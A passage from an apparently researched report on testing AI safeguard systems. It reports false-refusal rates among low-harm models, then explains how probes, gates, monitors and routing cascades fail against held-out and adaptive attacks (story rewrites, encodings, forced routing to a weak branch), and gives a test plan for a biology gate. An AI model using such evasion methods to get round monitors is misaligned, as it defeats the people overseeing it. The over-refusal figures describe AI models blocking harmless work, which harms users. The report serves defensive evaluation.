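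Comparisons based only on harm also favour models that refuse too much. In the full set of 44 models, the one with the least harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A tester should report false refusals alongside harm for every branch.

### Holding out whole kinds of input

Gates and probes also look better when the test resembles their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train probes to detect malicious prompts. In an ordinary test, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones 99.6% of the time. When he tested each dataset with a probe that hadn't trained on it, the overall figure fell to 91.2%, which means 22 times as many ranking errors. Across four models, the ordinary test overstated the figure by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

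The probes could partly succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Many datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so their formatting revealed the correct label, and a separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't solve the problem.

Google's tests of its Gemini probes are a good model for a held-out evaluation. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using different kinds of text from those in the final test, and excluded some kinds of attack from training. The table shows the share of hacking requests that their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, each missed.

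| Kind of attack | In the probe's training? | Probe missed | Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and undisguised | Yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Spread over several turns | Yes | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Inside very long prompts | No | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | No | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's low overall error score of 2.6% mostly reflects false alarms and barely measures how well it detects disguised attacks. A tester who tried only the known jailbreaks would have found the probe excellent. The stories that so often evaded it came from a single attempt per request, without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker could probably do better.

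### Forcing requests onto the weak branch

Bhatti and Vaddina also asked what would happen if an attacker could force requests onto a cascade's low-compute branch. They assumed this ability without demonstrating it, and cited Zhang and colleagues' work on rerouting as their reason for considering it.

The cascades in this analysis sent each AgentDojo task to a cheap model or a stronger one according to predicted risk. Thirteen of them completed enough tasks to be useful and caused less harm than the honest alternatives at the same planned cost. If the attacker forced every request to the cheap model, the outcome depended entirely on that model. Twelve of the thirteen were variants of one design, whose cheap model, Meta-SecAlign, was trained to resist planted instructions, and their rate of harm stayed at zero. In the other cascade, harm rose from 0.3% to 5.9% and the share of tasks completed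 fell from 71% to 30%.

The results for partial control are less useful because Bhatti and Vaddina forced a random share of requests onto the cheap branch, whereas a real attacker would choose the most advantageous ones. Only the results for no control and complete control are therefore trustworthy. Partial attacks could even make a cascade's results look better, because the cheap branch costs less.

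This suggests testing the system by sending every harmful request down every branch and recording the answers, which doesn't require inventing a rerouting attack. In System A, this would show that an attacker who always avoided the monitor could raise harmful answers from 13% to 25%. If the branches fail on different requests, an attacker who could choose the route for each request would succeed even more often, because only one branch would have to give a harmful answer.

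However, figures for single stages can't replace a measurement of the final outcome. In another of Bhatti and Vaddina's analyses, an attacker who knew the target model chose among published ways of planting malicious instructions, which cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 visibly recognised the attack from 22.6% to 3.0%. Bhatti and Vaddina then used logged runs of five models to estimate the effect on a system that hands a task to a fallback model whenever the first model raises no alarm. The attack lowered estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, because one of the fallbacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted the instructions the attacker had switched to. Without that fallback, the attack raised estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points, so the recognition rate alone couldn't have predicted whether harm would rise or fall.

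### Attackers who respond to the defence

A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, attackers who know how the defence works revise their attacks after seeing the results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the automated version as a loop in which a program proposes attacks, scores them, keeps the most promising and improves on them. They used this approach, along with a contest for more than 500 human attackers, to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

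Four of the 12 defenses were filters that resemble a gate. Three of these were small classifiers built on BERT. The automated attack got past three of the filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. It received each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary customer wouldn't get. But many of the successful attacks read like routine office messages, so a stricter threshold would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

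Meta-SecAlign was also among the 12. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with adaptive attacks. The 0% rate for Bhatti and Vaddina's cheap model also comes from fixed attacks, so it may be higher against an attacker who adapts.

Other retests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that bypassed all eight defences it tested, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence it tested. On one small model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

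A few defences have resisted attack in tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different protections. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a very small test of a defence outside the model, in which attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to the defence and 2.6% afterwards. Such defences may not help a topic gate much, because a program can search an answer for a known password, but no comparably simple rule identifies dangerous advice about biology.

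An adaptive test also depends on what the attacker can see and how long they can keep trying. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the attacker learns only whether each attempt worked. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker gets up to ten rounds and can read the defence's explanations. Testers should report these limits with the result. They should also say where they couldn't adapt an attack, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for one of its defences.

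It is still worth hiring people to attack the system. On a selected set of problems, Nasr and colleagues' human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A system that withstands every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to other attackers.

### A test plan

Suppose a provider wants to test a biology gate with a reasoning monitor behind it. Before training the gate or setting its threshold, the provider could divide the material like this:

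| | Training and thresholds | Test only |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili | Somali, Zulu, Bangla in Latin letters |
| Encodings | Base64, Caesar ciphers | Codes explained in the conversation, text without vowels |
| Topics | Viruses, bacteria | Toxins, fungi |

The test could then proceed in seven steps:

1. **Set the requirement.** The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends first stating what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The provider should also set a minimum recall for each test-only group, so that a good average can't excuse a failure in Somali.
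2. **Write matched requests.** Each harmful request needs a plain English version and a disguised one, along with harmless requests in the same language or code. Otherwise a gate could pass by flagging everything in an unfamiliar form.
3. **Check that the disguise works on the model.** With the safeguards off, the model should be able to give a useful answer.
4. **Change one thing at a time.** A Somali question about viruses tests only the new language. Combinations, such as a Somali question about toxins, can follow.
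5. **Run every request down every branch.** The provider records the gate's score, the monitor's verdict and the harm in the answer, then reports them separately for each group.
6. **Bring in adaptive attackers.** They should know the design and work on the gate alone as well as on the whole system. A second team with only a customer's view would show how much that knowledge helps.
7. **Read a sample of the answers.** Automated judges make mistakes, and an attack can fool the judge as well as the system. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason.

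Each group has to be fairly large. If the gate catches all of 100 independent requests, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 requests with no misses, so the seven test-only groups in the table would need around 2,100 harmful requests in total. Rewording the same question many times is a poor substitute for using independent ones. The 250 prompts in Zhang and colleagues' safety test, for example, came from only 50 questions.

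If the gate fails on Somali, the provider should train it on Somali and then use another unfamiliar language for the next test. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks keep appearing. The provider should also repeat the branch-by-branch test whenever it replaces the monitor or a fallback model, even if the gate hasn't changed.
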